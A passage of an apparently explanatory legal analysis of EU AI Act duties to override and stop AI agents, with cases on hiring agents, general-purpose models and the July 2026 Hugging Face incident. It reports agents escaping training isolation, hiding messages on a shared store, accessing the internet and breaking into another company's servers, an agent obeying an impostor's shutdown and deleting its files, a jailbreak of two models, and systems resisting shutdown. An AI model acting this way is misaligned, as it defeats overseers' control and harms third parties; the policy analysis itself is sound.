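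Little of the draft standard's content is public. Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 drafts, but confidentiality rules prevented them from citing the text. Their account of what the standard will need to address is therefore mostly inferred from Article 14. For agents, they expect that providers will have to document the level of autonomy, the kind of reasoning the system uses, whether it keeps learning and how oversight affects that learning. They would also include the consequences of taking an action and of not taking it, which matters when a held decision leaves someone waiting.

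In early 2026 the draft had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment and national bodies vote. To finish by their end-of-year target, CEN and CENELEC had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote. The Annex III duties apply only from December 2027, so a standard published several months late could still help providers of hiring agents.

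It may not resolve the dispute about individual decisions. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, which predicted that the standards would probably not deal fully with the risks from agents. A draft international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which went to a ballot in November 2025, has a similar limitation. It assumes that a system presents separate outputs to a human reviewer, as a ranking tool does, so it fits poorly with an agent that runs all night.

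### When system-level oversight satisfies the override duty

The phrase "in any particular situation" in point (d) means that the overseer must be able to use the power in whichever case calls for it, but need not examine all the others. A recruiter who chooses not to open a file still has this power, but one who has no way to open it does not, even with an excellent view of the system as a whole.

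System-level oversight can therefore satisfy the override duty if the overseer can still intervene in individual cases. The provider has to supply a way to flag doubtful cases to the overseer and a way for the overseer to find and open any other case. The overseer must be able to change one result without shutting down the whole system. For decisions with serious effects, this has to be possible before the output takes effect or while the employer can still undo it.

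Whether a recruiter can override a rejection also depends on time. At three minutes a file, reading all 200 rejections would take ten hours, while reading the 27 flagged files and the random sample of 20 would take about two hours and twenty minutes. A recruiter who starts at nine could finish the smaller set before noon. If the rejection emails go out at nine, this recruiter has no real opportunity to override any of them, so the employer would have to hold the emails until noon or have someone start earlier.

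A provider should be able to show that the arrangement works. Bauer points out that an authority can easily check whether the employer has assigned and trained an overseer, but that neither proves the overseer can catch a mistake. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Nannini and colleagues want a record of each case sent to a person, what the person saw, and what they decided and why. A provider could also test this directly by placing known errors in a practice batch and counting how many the recruiter finds.

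System-level oversight defeats the purpose of the duty when the overseer sees only averages and can only stop the whole system. Suppose the recruiter's screen shows that the agent rejected 62% of applicants last night, within the normal range, and offers a button to halt the agent. The recruiter can follow every instruction and still be unable to help an applicant who should have had an interview. This arrangement may satisfy the stop duty, but it does not satisfy point (d), because the recruiter has no particular output to disregard, override or reverse.

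## Who may order a stop, who must, and when operation may resume

The AI Act requires the provider to supply a halt button but has few rules on its use. A recruiter with a working button may still want a manager's permission before pressing it. Perez observes that Article 14 does not settle who may order a halt, what evidence justifies one, or who is responsible if it comes too late or proves unnecessary. Part of the answer has to come from the duties that other parts of the Act place on the provider, the deployer and the national authorities.

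### The provider's instructions and the overseer's authority

Perez notes that Annex IV and Article 13(3)(d), the rules on documenting oversight measures, name only one technical measure, which is one that helps people interpret the output. A provider could therefore describe the stop button accurately without saying when anyone should press it.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The word "authority" is the closest the Act comes to specifying who may order a stop. If an employer makes a recruiter who oversees the system wait for a manager's approval to stop it at three in the morning, the employer has not given the recruiter the authority to do the task. Article 26(2) does not protect an overseer who stops the system in good faith but is wrong. An employer that wants its recruiter to act promptly should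 put in writing that a mistaken stop will not count against them.

The duty to provide a way to stop the system can also fall on a company that has little control over it. Under Article 25, an employer that turns a general office agent into a hiring tool becomes its provider, though the original vendor may keep running it. The vendor normally owes the employer technical access and help, but Perez points out that the Act directs this help mainly at the conformity assessment. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but it doesn't specify what they owe each other when the system has to stop. The employer should add a clause that does, such as one requiring the vendor to cut off the agent within five minutes of a verified request.

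### Whether deployers must use the provider's measures

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not put them into practice. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but doubt that this general duty clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms.

The Act's text is less favourable to deployers than this suggests. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to include the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow those instructions. If the instructions tell an employer to hold every rejection email until an overseer has reviewed the flagged cases, an employer that sends the emails at once is in breach. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for implementing the measures the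 provider indicates, which implies that they will implement them. Article 27 implies the same for deployers that must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, such as public bodies, because their assessment has to describe how they implement human oversight.

The objection is still partly valid when the instructions recommend oversight measures rather than require them. An instruction such as "We recommend regular review" hardly obliges anybody to do anything, and a vendor that sells its agent as labour-saving has a reason to write it that way. The word "appropriate" also lets a small employer argue that an expensive measure goes too far. The objection overstates the law, but it describes a real risk when a provider leaves the difficult part of oversight to its customers. A provider that relies on a deployer's measure to satisfy Article 14 should make that measure a condition of use.

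### When the deployer must suspend use

Under Article 26(5), the deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. "Reason to consider" does not require proof. If an agent marks down people with career breaks, many of them women, the deployer would probably have to suspend it as soon as someone noticed the pattern. The duty is less clear if the agent rejects people because it misread a certificate requirement, since an unfair rejection does not always threaten a fundamental right.

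Perez objects that the companies involved judge this for themselves. The provider writes the instructions, the deployer monitors the system against them, and the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding risks that the provider missed. An airline, by comparison, can challenge the manufacturer using its own engineers and flight data, and can also rely on independent investigators. An employer cannot inspect the model inside its hiring agent, but it can sample the agent's rejections. This gives it some evidence of its own but does not explain what went wrong.

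The wording also has a gap, because it covers only risks that arise when the system is used according to the instructions. Read literally, it does not require an employer that has ignored the instructions to suspend use, although Article 26(1) still requires the employer to follow them. A court would probably be reluctant to let the employer benefit from its own breach.

A suspension ends only that employer's use. If other employers rent the same agent, theirs keep running until the provider takes corrective action or an authority intervenes. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running, and Perez says the rules set the order in which companies tell one another about a problem but not the order in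 which they must act.

### What the authorities can do

Under Article 79, if an authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaches the Act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority must take provisional measures. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. Article 83 covers persistent formal breaches, such as missing technical documentation.

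Perez is right that no authority may operate the stop that Article 14 requires. An inspector cannot press the button or order the recruiter to press it. But he also classifies the EU's public powers as reaching only a system's availability on the market. This understates them, because a recall, as the EU defines it, can mean disabling a system already in use, as Perez acknowledges in a note. An authority can therefore have a running agent disabled, but only slowly and through the company. The Act sets a period for corrective action but no deadline for the authority to decide that action is needed. Even after that decision, an agent that rejects 200 people every working night could reject another 3,000 during a correction period of 15 working days.

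### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out how this works in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported AI harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, and he set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then coded the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed before he resolved the full set, and decided some of the hard cases himself. After he removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

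In 972 cases (80%), no person or mechanism stopped the system before the harm was complete. A withdrawal after that point does not count as a stop. For example, a security robot collided with a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. That case counts as unstopped, although the mall docked its robots within days. Companies, authorities, courts and infrastructure providers accounted for 209 of the 241 stops, and a technical cutoff inside the system accounted for the other 32.

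The coding also covered whether the unstopped incidents could have been stopped, and in principle all of them could. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal authority to require a stop or nobody had built the technical means.

| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
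| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The missing element also varied by type of harm. It was legal authority in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of those of physical harm. Perez illustrates the legal gap with COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

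The 80% figure is fairly robust to the coding and would rise to about 86% if the contested cases went the other way, though reports of harm tend to omit successful stops. The split between legal and technical gaps is much less robust. The two models' codings of whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60% of incidents. When Perez re-examined 24 cases where the codings matched, chosen because they were difficult or serious, he changed five. Under one of his rules, harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, counted as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%.

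The deepfake rule has little effect on the agentic row, but that row covers only 35 incidents. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots, so the study provides little evidence about hiring agents. If the pattern holds, the AI Act fills part of each gap. Articles 26(5) and 79 to 83 provide authority over systems that score or rank people, and Article 14(4)(e) requires a technical means of stopping, but only for high-risk systems. In 340 cases a stop was available but went unused, so another button would have made no difference.

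### Stop rules in other countries

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and policies on AI for binding stop requirements. He included any power of a public authority to order a halt, any duty on a company to carry one out, and any duty to build in the ability to stop. Only seven had such a requirement: the AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Most of these provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's use. Only the AI Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation.

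The figure of seven out of forty understates how common stop rules are. At least eleven of the forty are voluntary documents, such as company frameworks, and thirteen are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. Leaving out those eleven and counting the chatbot laws as one gives seven out of seventeen. The survey also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, a category that would include the EU's trading rules.

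| | EU AI Act | Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can require a running system to stop | The market surveillance authority, through a recall | The head of any central administrative agency | The competent state agency |
| When | After finding a risk or breach | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | When necessary, in response to a serious incident |
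| What companies must do without an order | The deployer suspends use on reason to consider a risk; the provider corrects a breach | No duty to stop | The developer and provider rectify, suspend or recall after a serious incident |

Korea's power is the quickest on paper, because the company must comply with a request unless it has good cause not to. But the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies adopt an emergency shutdown function, so a company could receive a request and have no such function to activate. The law also puts no single agency in charge. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

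Perez thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibility more completely than any other national law. Its main weakness is that the authority normally has to wait for a serious incident before it can act. For systems already in use when the law took effect, a temporary rule lets the authority act on a risk of serious harm alone.

According to Perez, Korea's rule and this temporary Vietnamese one are the only risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's own judgement. Perez seems to overlook Article 82 of the AI Act, which lets an authority act on a risk even if the system breaks no rule. The EU does lack an emergency procedure by comparison.

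### Perez's proposed reforms

Perez would add such a procedure as part of a two-layer reform. The first layer is meant to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous agent. Each company that controls a point where the agent can be halted, from the model's provider to the data centre, would have to maintain the means to halt it and use them when ordered. If serious harm were imminent, a public agency could order hosting companies and other infrastructure firms to interrupt a specified activity. A plan drawn up before deployment would bind all of them.

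He doubts that goodwill would be enough, and cites the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything.

An employer can deal with a faulty hiring agent without public authorities having power over data centres. That power would matter more in a case like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but even then an agency could not have ordered OpenAI to halt the agents until someone had traced them. Emergency powers would therefore need the kind of traceability that trading firms already have.

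Three smaller proposals would fit into the AI Act more easily. Deployers would get access to the provider's validation and testing procedures. They would report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, instead of to the provider first. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The deadline would probably make the most difference, since a limit of 15 working days has little effect if the decision that precedes it can take months. Simultaneous reporting would change less, because Article 26(5) already requires deployers to report serious incidents immediately.

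The second layer is designed for cases in which a stop fails. Equipment that an agent controls would need a manual stop that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without the AI. This would also protect callers if someone halted an agent that ranks emergency calls. The law could also delay specified irreversible actions, as the outbox delays the rejection emails, and require institutions to keep copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them.

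### Mistaken, excessive and fraudulent stops

If more people can stop an agent, impostors have more people to imitate. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and then gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. Perez concludes that a mechanism independent of the agent should check who is issuing a stop command and whether that person has the authority to do so. The agent should play no part in deciding whether a valid command applies to it.

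These checks take time, and the recruiter should not have to look for a second password while the agent sends two emails a second. One solution is to let a recruiter who is already logged in stop the agent with one click, and to verify requests from anyone else. The command should also only stop the agent. Most of the damage in the stranger's case came from deleting files and transferring privileges, which a stop procedure should not do.

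A genuine order can also stop more than necessary. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

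To limit such errors, Perez would require each emergency order to state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency showed a continuing need, and be open to prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, contains a review procedure of this kind. A company would have 48 hours to request reconsideration, and the government would have five days to decide. The order would remain in force during that time.

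When a recruiter stops an AI agent, a formal appeal is hardly necessary because the employer can review the decision the next morning. Where stopping the agent is itself dangerous, as with emergency calls, a tested fallback protects callers better than restricting who may stop it, because that restriction would leave them exposed to a faulty agent.

### Starting again

According to Perez, none of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Vietnam's agency can require a reassessment, but the law does not make restarting depend on the result. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires the deployer to suspend use but does not specify when the suspension ends. The natural reading is that it lasts as long as the deployer has reason to consider that the risk remains. On that reading, the deployer decides for itself when to resume, as it did when to stop,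 perhaps with nothing but the vendor's assurance that the fault is fixed.

Other provisions sometimes limit when an employer may restart an agent. If the repair is a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. If an authority has had the agent disabled, the employer cannot simply switch it back on. If neither applies, the Act does not clearly prevent the employer from restarting the agent within the hour.

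The return of Anthropic's models suggests a better sequence, although no statute required it. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated weakness, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was released worldwide on 1 July. The essential elements are a known cause, a fix, a test by someone other than the company that made the fix, and a limited restart.

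If the recruiter stopped the hiring agent because of a mistaken note in its memory, the employer first restores a clean copy of the memory. A compliance officer then runs the agent on the fixed set of past applications. For the first week after the restart, the agent holds all rejections until someone has reviewed them. The compliance officer, who is under no pressure to fill the vacancies, decides when to return to normal operation.

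If this procedure takes the agent out of normal service for a week after every stop, the recruiter will hesitate to press the button on a suspicion. The employer could let recruiters restart the agent on their own after a false alarm, provided they record the reason, and require the full procedure only when someone has found a fault.

If the fault is in the general-purpose model inside the agent, the employer and the vendor may both be unable to repair it. They can switch to another model or leave the agent off until the model's provider acts, but Article 14 imposes no duty on a company that supplies only the model.

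## What the duties leave out for general-purpose models

Article 14 places no duty on a company that supplies only a model. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds an interface and surrounding software. Nannini and colleagues therefore count an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects, often with two responsible companies. The high-risk rules may cover the agent, but the model falls under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, whose main duties, in Articles 53 and 55, include neither an override nor a stop.

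### What the model's provider must do instead

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and mostly concerns information. The provider must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose failures could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duties began to apply in August 2025,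 but models already on the market by then come under the Act only from 2 August 2027, according to the AI Act Service Desk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out providers' duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that follow it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Appendix 1.4 lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess if their models pose systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories therefore have to consider whether anyone could still stop the model, which is close to the concern behind Article 14(4)(e). Gardhouse and colleagues add that signatories must test the model with the kinds of tools an agent would use, not only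 with single questions.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, market or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model's availability, or withdrawing or recalling it. Because the measure covers use, it could require a company to stop running a model that it has never sold.

Measure 4.2 is the nearest thing to a stop duty for models, but the Code prescribes no emergency stop. The provider itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. The measure does not specify how quickly the model must go offline, who may order this outside working hours, or what should happen to agents halfway through a task. Gardhouse and Oueslati list how to handle loss-of-control risk for agents among the most pressing questions for AI Office guidance.

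The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, dated 28 October 2026, interprets the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who at a provider is responsible for systemic risk. The provider must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. None is explicitly a power to halt a model. A provider could sensibly give that power to the risk owner, who under Measure 8.2 must have enough staff, money, information and computing resources. The publication contains recommendations and a checklist, and is not an enforcement action.

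### Removing a model from the market

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may also request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, or reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Under point (c) of the first paragraph, it may request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover. The size of the team suggests that the Commission will have to choose its cases carefully.

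Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls removal the most extreme measure available. Article 93 does not expressly require the Commission to try milder measures first, and its only condition on point (c) is the general test that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the AI Office would probably begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Lawfare compares this process to the commitments procedure in competition law, where cases often take a year or more.

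A provider can take down a hosted model much faster than that. According to a press report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 after the US government's order in June 2026. But even a removal that fast under Article 93 would not be a stop in the sense of Article 14(4)(e).

Recalling a model can leave some agents that use it running and stop others that were working properly. Suppose the provider refuses all new requests from noon. The recruitment agent, halfway through closing rejected applicants' files, can still carry out the tool calls it has already received. Another agent, which uses the same model to rank emergency calls, stops ranking them although nothing was wrong with it. A third company runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers, where the provider's refusal has no effect.

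It is also uncertain what recalling a model would involve, because Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. By analogy, recalling a model could mean disabling its use, which a provider can do on its own servers. For copies on other people's machines, the provider can usually do little more than ask those people to stop using them.

### A coding agent outside Annex III

The first gap concerns agents with no high-risk purpose. Suppose a company sells a coding agent, built on its own model, that can change a customer's live database. Writing code is not an Annex III use, so the company has no stop duty. Nannini and colleagues find that such agents fall under the Act's transparency rules, and under the Cyber Resilience Act if their code goes into products with digital elements.

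If an agent deletes one customer's database, Article 55 is unlikely to cover the loss, because a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market and be capable of spreading at scale. The same fault in thousands of customers' agents might qualify. If so, the model's provider should have considered it when testing the model with tools, but it is unclear how far this duty extends. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask what counts as "foreseeable" integration of a model into agents, and whether its provider bears any responsibility for harm that emerges only when agents interact.

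The AI Office has gained some power over the agent itself. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspections, for AI systems within its remit. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the same office can examine both the coding agent and the model inside it.

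However, this does not create a stop duty. An order under Article 79 depends on a breach, and there may be none when a coding agent that meets the Act's transparency requirements deletes a database. Article 82, which needs no breach, covers only high-risk systems.

### A general assistant that an employer uses for recruitment

An employer that connects a general office assistant to its personnel files and uses it to rank job applicants may become the system's provider under Article 25 and be entitled to the original vendor's help. In the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the rule on changes of purpose applies only to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk".

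Combined with the Commission's draft classification guidelines, this condition will often leave the employer with no right to the vendor's help. A vendor that has not consistently excluded high-risk uses is already the provider of a high-risk system and must provide the override and stop functions itself. The employer takes over the provider's role mainly when the vendor has excluded those uses, but a consistent exclusion will often also meet the exception in Article 25(2) that frees the vendor from its duty to cooperate.

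So the employer may take on the whole of Article 14 when the vendor owes it no help under Article 25(2). But a vendor that sold a tool only for drafting letters, which is not a high-risk use, and never mentioned converting it to a high-risk one would still have to cooperate. If the vendor has ruled out recruitment, the employer can build a stop from the parts it controls, such as the assistant's access to email and personnel files, or choose a product whose vendor accepts the use. Choosing another product is usually better, because the employer also has to carry out a conformity assessment, which is hard to do for software it can't examine.

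### An agent built on a rented model

The provider of a hiring agent often rents its model from another company over the internet and cannot inspect the model's weights or training. This matters little for halting the agent, since the provider can block tool calls at a gateway, withdraw credentials and shut down its own software without knowing why the model made a request.

Renting the model causes two other problems. Some model companies run tools, such as web search or code execution, on their own servers. Those actions don't pass through a gateway on the agent provider's side, so stopping them requires a cancel command from the model company. The model company may also replace the model with a new version, and the agent provider's earlier tests of its triggers and limits are then weak evidence that they still work.

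The main remedy is the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between a provider and its suppliers. For Article 14, it should cover the cancel command, notice of new versions and a log of actions on the supplier's servers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act assigns. For instance, a cloud company may operate between the provider and the supplier, in which case it has to pass on the cancel command.

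Article 53 entitles the agent's provider to some information even without a written agreement, although free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they carry systemic risk. Article 25(4) also exempts free and open-source components, but it expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. Read literally, it requires a company that publishes a model for anyone to download to have a written agreement with every provider that puts the model into a high-risk system, even though the company will not know who most of them are. A standard set of terms published with the model is probably the most that anyone can expect.

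Gardhouse and colleagues explain that no contract can close the gap entirely, because some risks arise only once somebody combines a model with particular tools in a particular setting. The model's provider cannot anticipate those risks, and the agent's provider cannot see what in the model might produce them.

### What happened in July 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a harder test of the rules for models than any of these cases, because the model mainly involved had never been on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to May, when agents in training runs began getting around the controls meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. They used a shared software store as a message board. In early July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the store,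 which also erased the messages. The company then resumed its tests.

These tests measured how well the models could break into software, and OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards. The agents soon regained access to the internet, searched other companies' systems for ways to score well, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July because of an alert about a separate intrusion into its own network. The next day it linked the runs to the Hugging Face break-in.

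According to Perez, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI commissioned this analysis and limited it to 7–13 July. The analysis is therefore useful outside evidence about the attack, but not about the weeks before it or the six days until OpenAI noticed. The weeks before the attack matter because an OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the outage in July did not grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

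A duty to install a stop button would have changed nothing in this case, because OpenAI owned the models, ran the tests and could already stop the agents whenever it chose. But no alert reached anyone who understood it, and OpenAI left the runs going for eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face.

Limits on each run might have helped. According to OpenAI, the agents chiefly responsible used a great deal of computation on tasks they could not solve. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A cap on effort per task would probably have ended many of those runs early, much as a count limit halts the recruitment agent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The company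 made that judgement in hindsight about its own product, but if it is right, the model with the least protection was the one that only the company could use.

### Which duties applied

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Two models took part, and the exclusion affects them differently. One was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its July update (OpenAI, 2026), and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. The table is based on the assumption that GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market and counts as a model with systemic risk.

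| Provision | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 (override and stop) | Does not apply; a security test is not a high-risk use | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| Article 2(8) (exclusion for testing) | Probably applies | Does not apply to tests after release |
| Article 55 (systemic risk and incident reports) | Doubtful | Applies |
| Article 93(1)(c) (removal from the market) | No market from which to remove it | Available since 2 August 2026 |

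GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the break-ins and copied private test data, so OpenAI probably had reporting duties for that model. Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, signatories have five days to send a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July. The Commission could not yet have enforced it, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

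Of the several arguments that the Act also covered the research model, the one based on Article 2(8) fails. That article does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did attack another company's servers. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside one, so its failed laboratory test does not meet that definition, however harmful the results.

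A better argument that the Act applies is based on the company's own use of the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that if internal use fell outside the Act, the law would cover weaker models but not the most capable ones, which companies often use internally first. The argument is persuasive for a model that does a company's daily work but less so for one under test, and Pistillo accepts that research and testing before internal deployment arguably remain outside the Act. For the Act to apply on this basis, OpenAI would also have had to use the model in the EU.

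Article 2(6) is a further obstacle because it excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the exclusion narrowly by comparing it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale research under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On that comparison, 1,200 agents with an unnoticed route to the internet look much less like small-scale, controlled research. But the chemicals law is only an analogy, and the AI Act defines neither kind of research.

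The strongest basis for extending OpenAI's duties to the research model may be the idea of a model's lifecycle. The Code requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that lifecycle, including development before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat later development from the same large initial training run as part of one model's lifecycle. If the research model came from the same run as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's duties for the released model might extend to it. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, which does not establish whether they share a training run. If they don't, the Act probably imposed no duty on OpenAI to be able to stop the research model, which did most of the damage.

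### Whether models should have a stop duty of their own

One reason for such a duty is that a rule based on intended purpose will always miss a model that its provider is only testing, as well as a coding agent with no listed purpose. The company that runs a model on its servers can also see patterns that no customer can, such as the same fault appearing in hundreds of agents, and can cut off all those agents together. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some safeguards work more reliably in the model than in every product built on it. The Code already asks providers to assess whether people could lose the ability to shut a model down, so requiring providers to show that they can shut it down would be a small step.

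Opponents of a model-level stop can reply that the risk depends on how a model is used. The same model may summarise letters for one customer and rank emergency calls for another. Its provider does not know what a safe state would be for either use, so a model-level stop is likely to be abrupt and leave work half finished. A single switch for thousands of businesses would also attract attackers and give governments a way to apply pressure.

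Released weights pose a harder problem for a stop duty, because anyone can copy and run them and no switch controls all the copies. A strict duty would in effect ban publishing capable models, while exempting them would give people with bad intentions a reason to use them. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its research model soon, though it has some interest in saying this because it keeps its best weights private.

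Most of these objections concern a switch for the model itself. The duty could instead fall on whoever runs a model with systemic risk, on their own or rented computers. This operator would have to be able to halt a single run, one customer's use or a group of agents without halting the rest. It would also have to limit each run and make sure alerts reach someone with the authority to act. The operator of a hosted model would be the company that hosts it. If the weights are published, the operator would be whoever runs the copy, so the duty would cover ordinary businesses but could not realistically be enforced against criminals. The customer would still have to define its own agent's safe state, since only the customer knows what the agent is doing. Trading venues and trading firms already divide responsibilities in roughly this way.

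For models on the market, the AI Office could do much of this through guidance on how to reduce loss-of-control risk under Article 55. Guidance is probably not enough for models that a company never releases, because it cannot override the exclusion in Article 2(8). The legislature would have to narrow that exclusion, perhaps only for tests in which a highly capable model can run code on a network. That would make research somewhat more expensive, but most of the added cost would be for monitoring that OpenAI has said it is now introducing.

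Such a duty would also have to cover what happens after the halt. The shared software store was rebuilt on 8 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, and the agents had a new message board by that same day.

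## Systems that may resist a stop, and whether the Act requires corrigibility

A stop can fail because the overseer is slow, a sub-agent is running on another machine or the necessary legal power is missing. It can also fail because the agent acts to keep itself running. Perez points out that rules on stopping AI, including Article 14(4)(e), rarely specify how to deal with a system that resists or evades a stop. A provider therefore needs to know whether the stop duty covers only the stop mechanism or also the system's behaviour.

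### What corrigibility means

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not act to prevent them. Soares and colleagues set out four criteria in 2015, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates. A corrigible system:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
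- tends to repair safety measures, such as a stop button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it as it evolves.

This is much more than halting on command. A hiring agent might halt immediately when the recruiter presses the button but still fail the second criterion, because its misleading summaries gave the recruiter no reason to press it earlier.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a narrower target, an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out a program that is easy to stop only because it does nothing.

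### Why a system might avoid a stop

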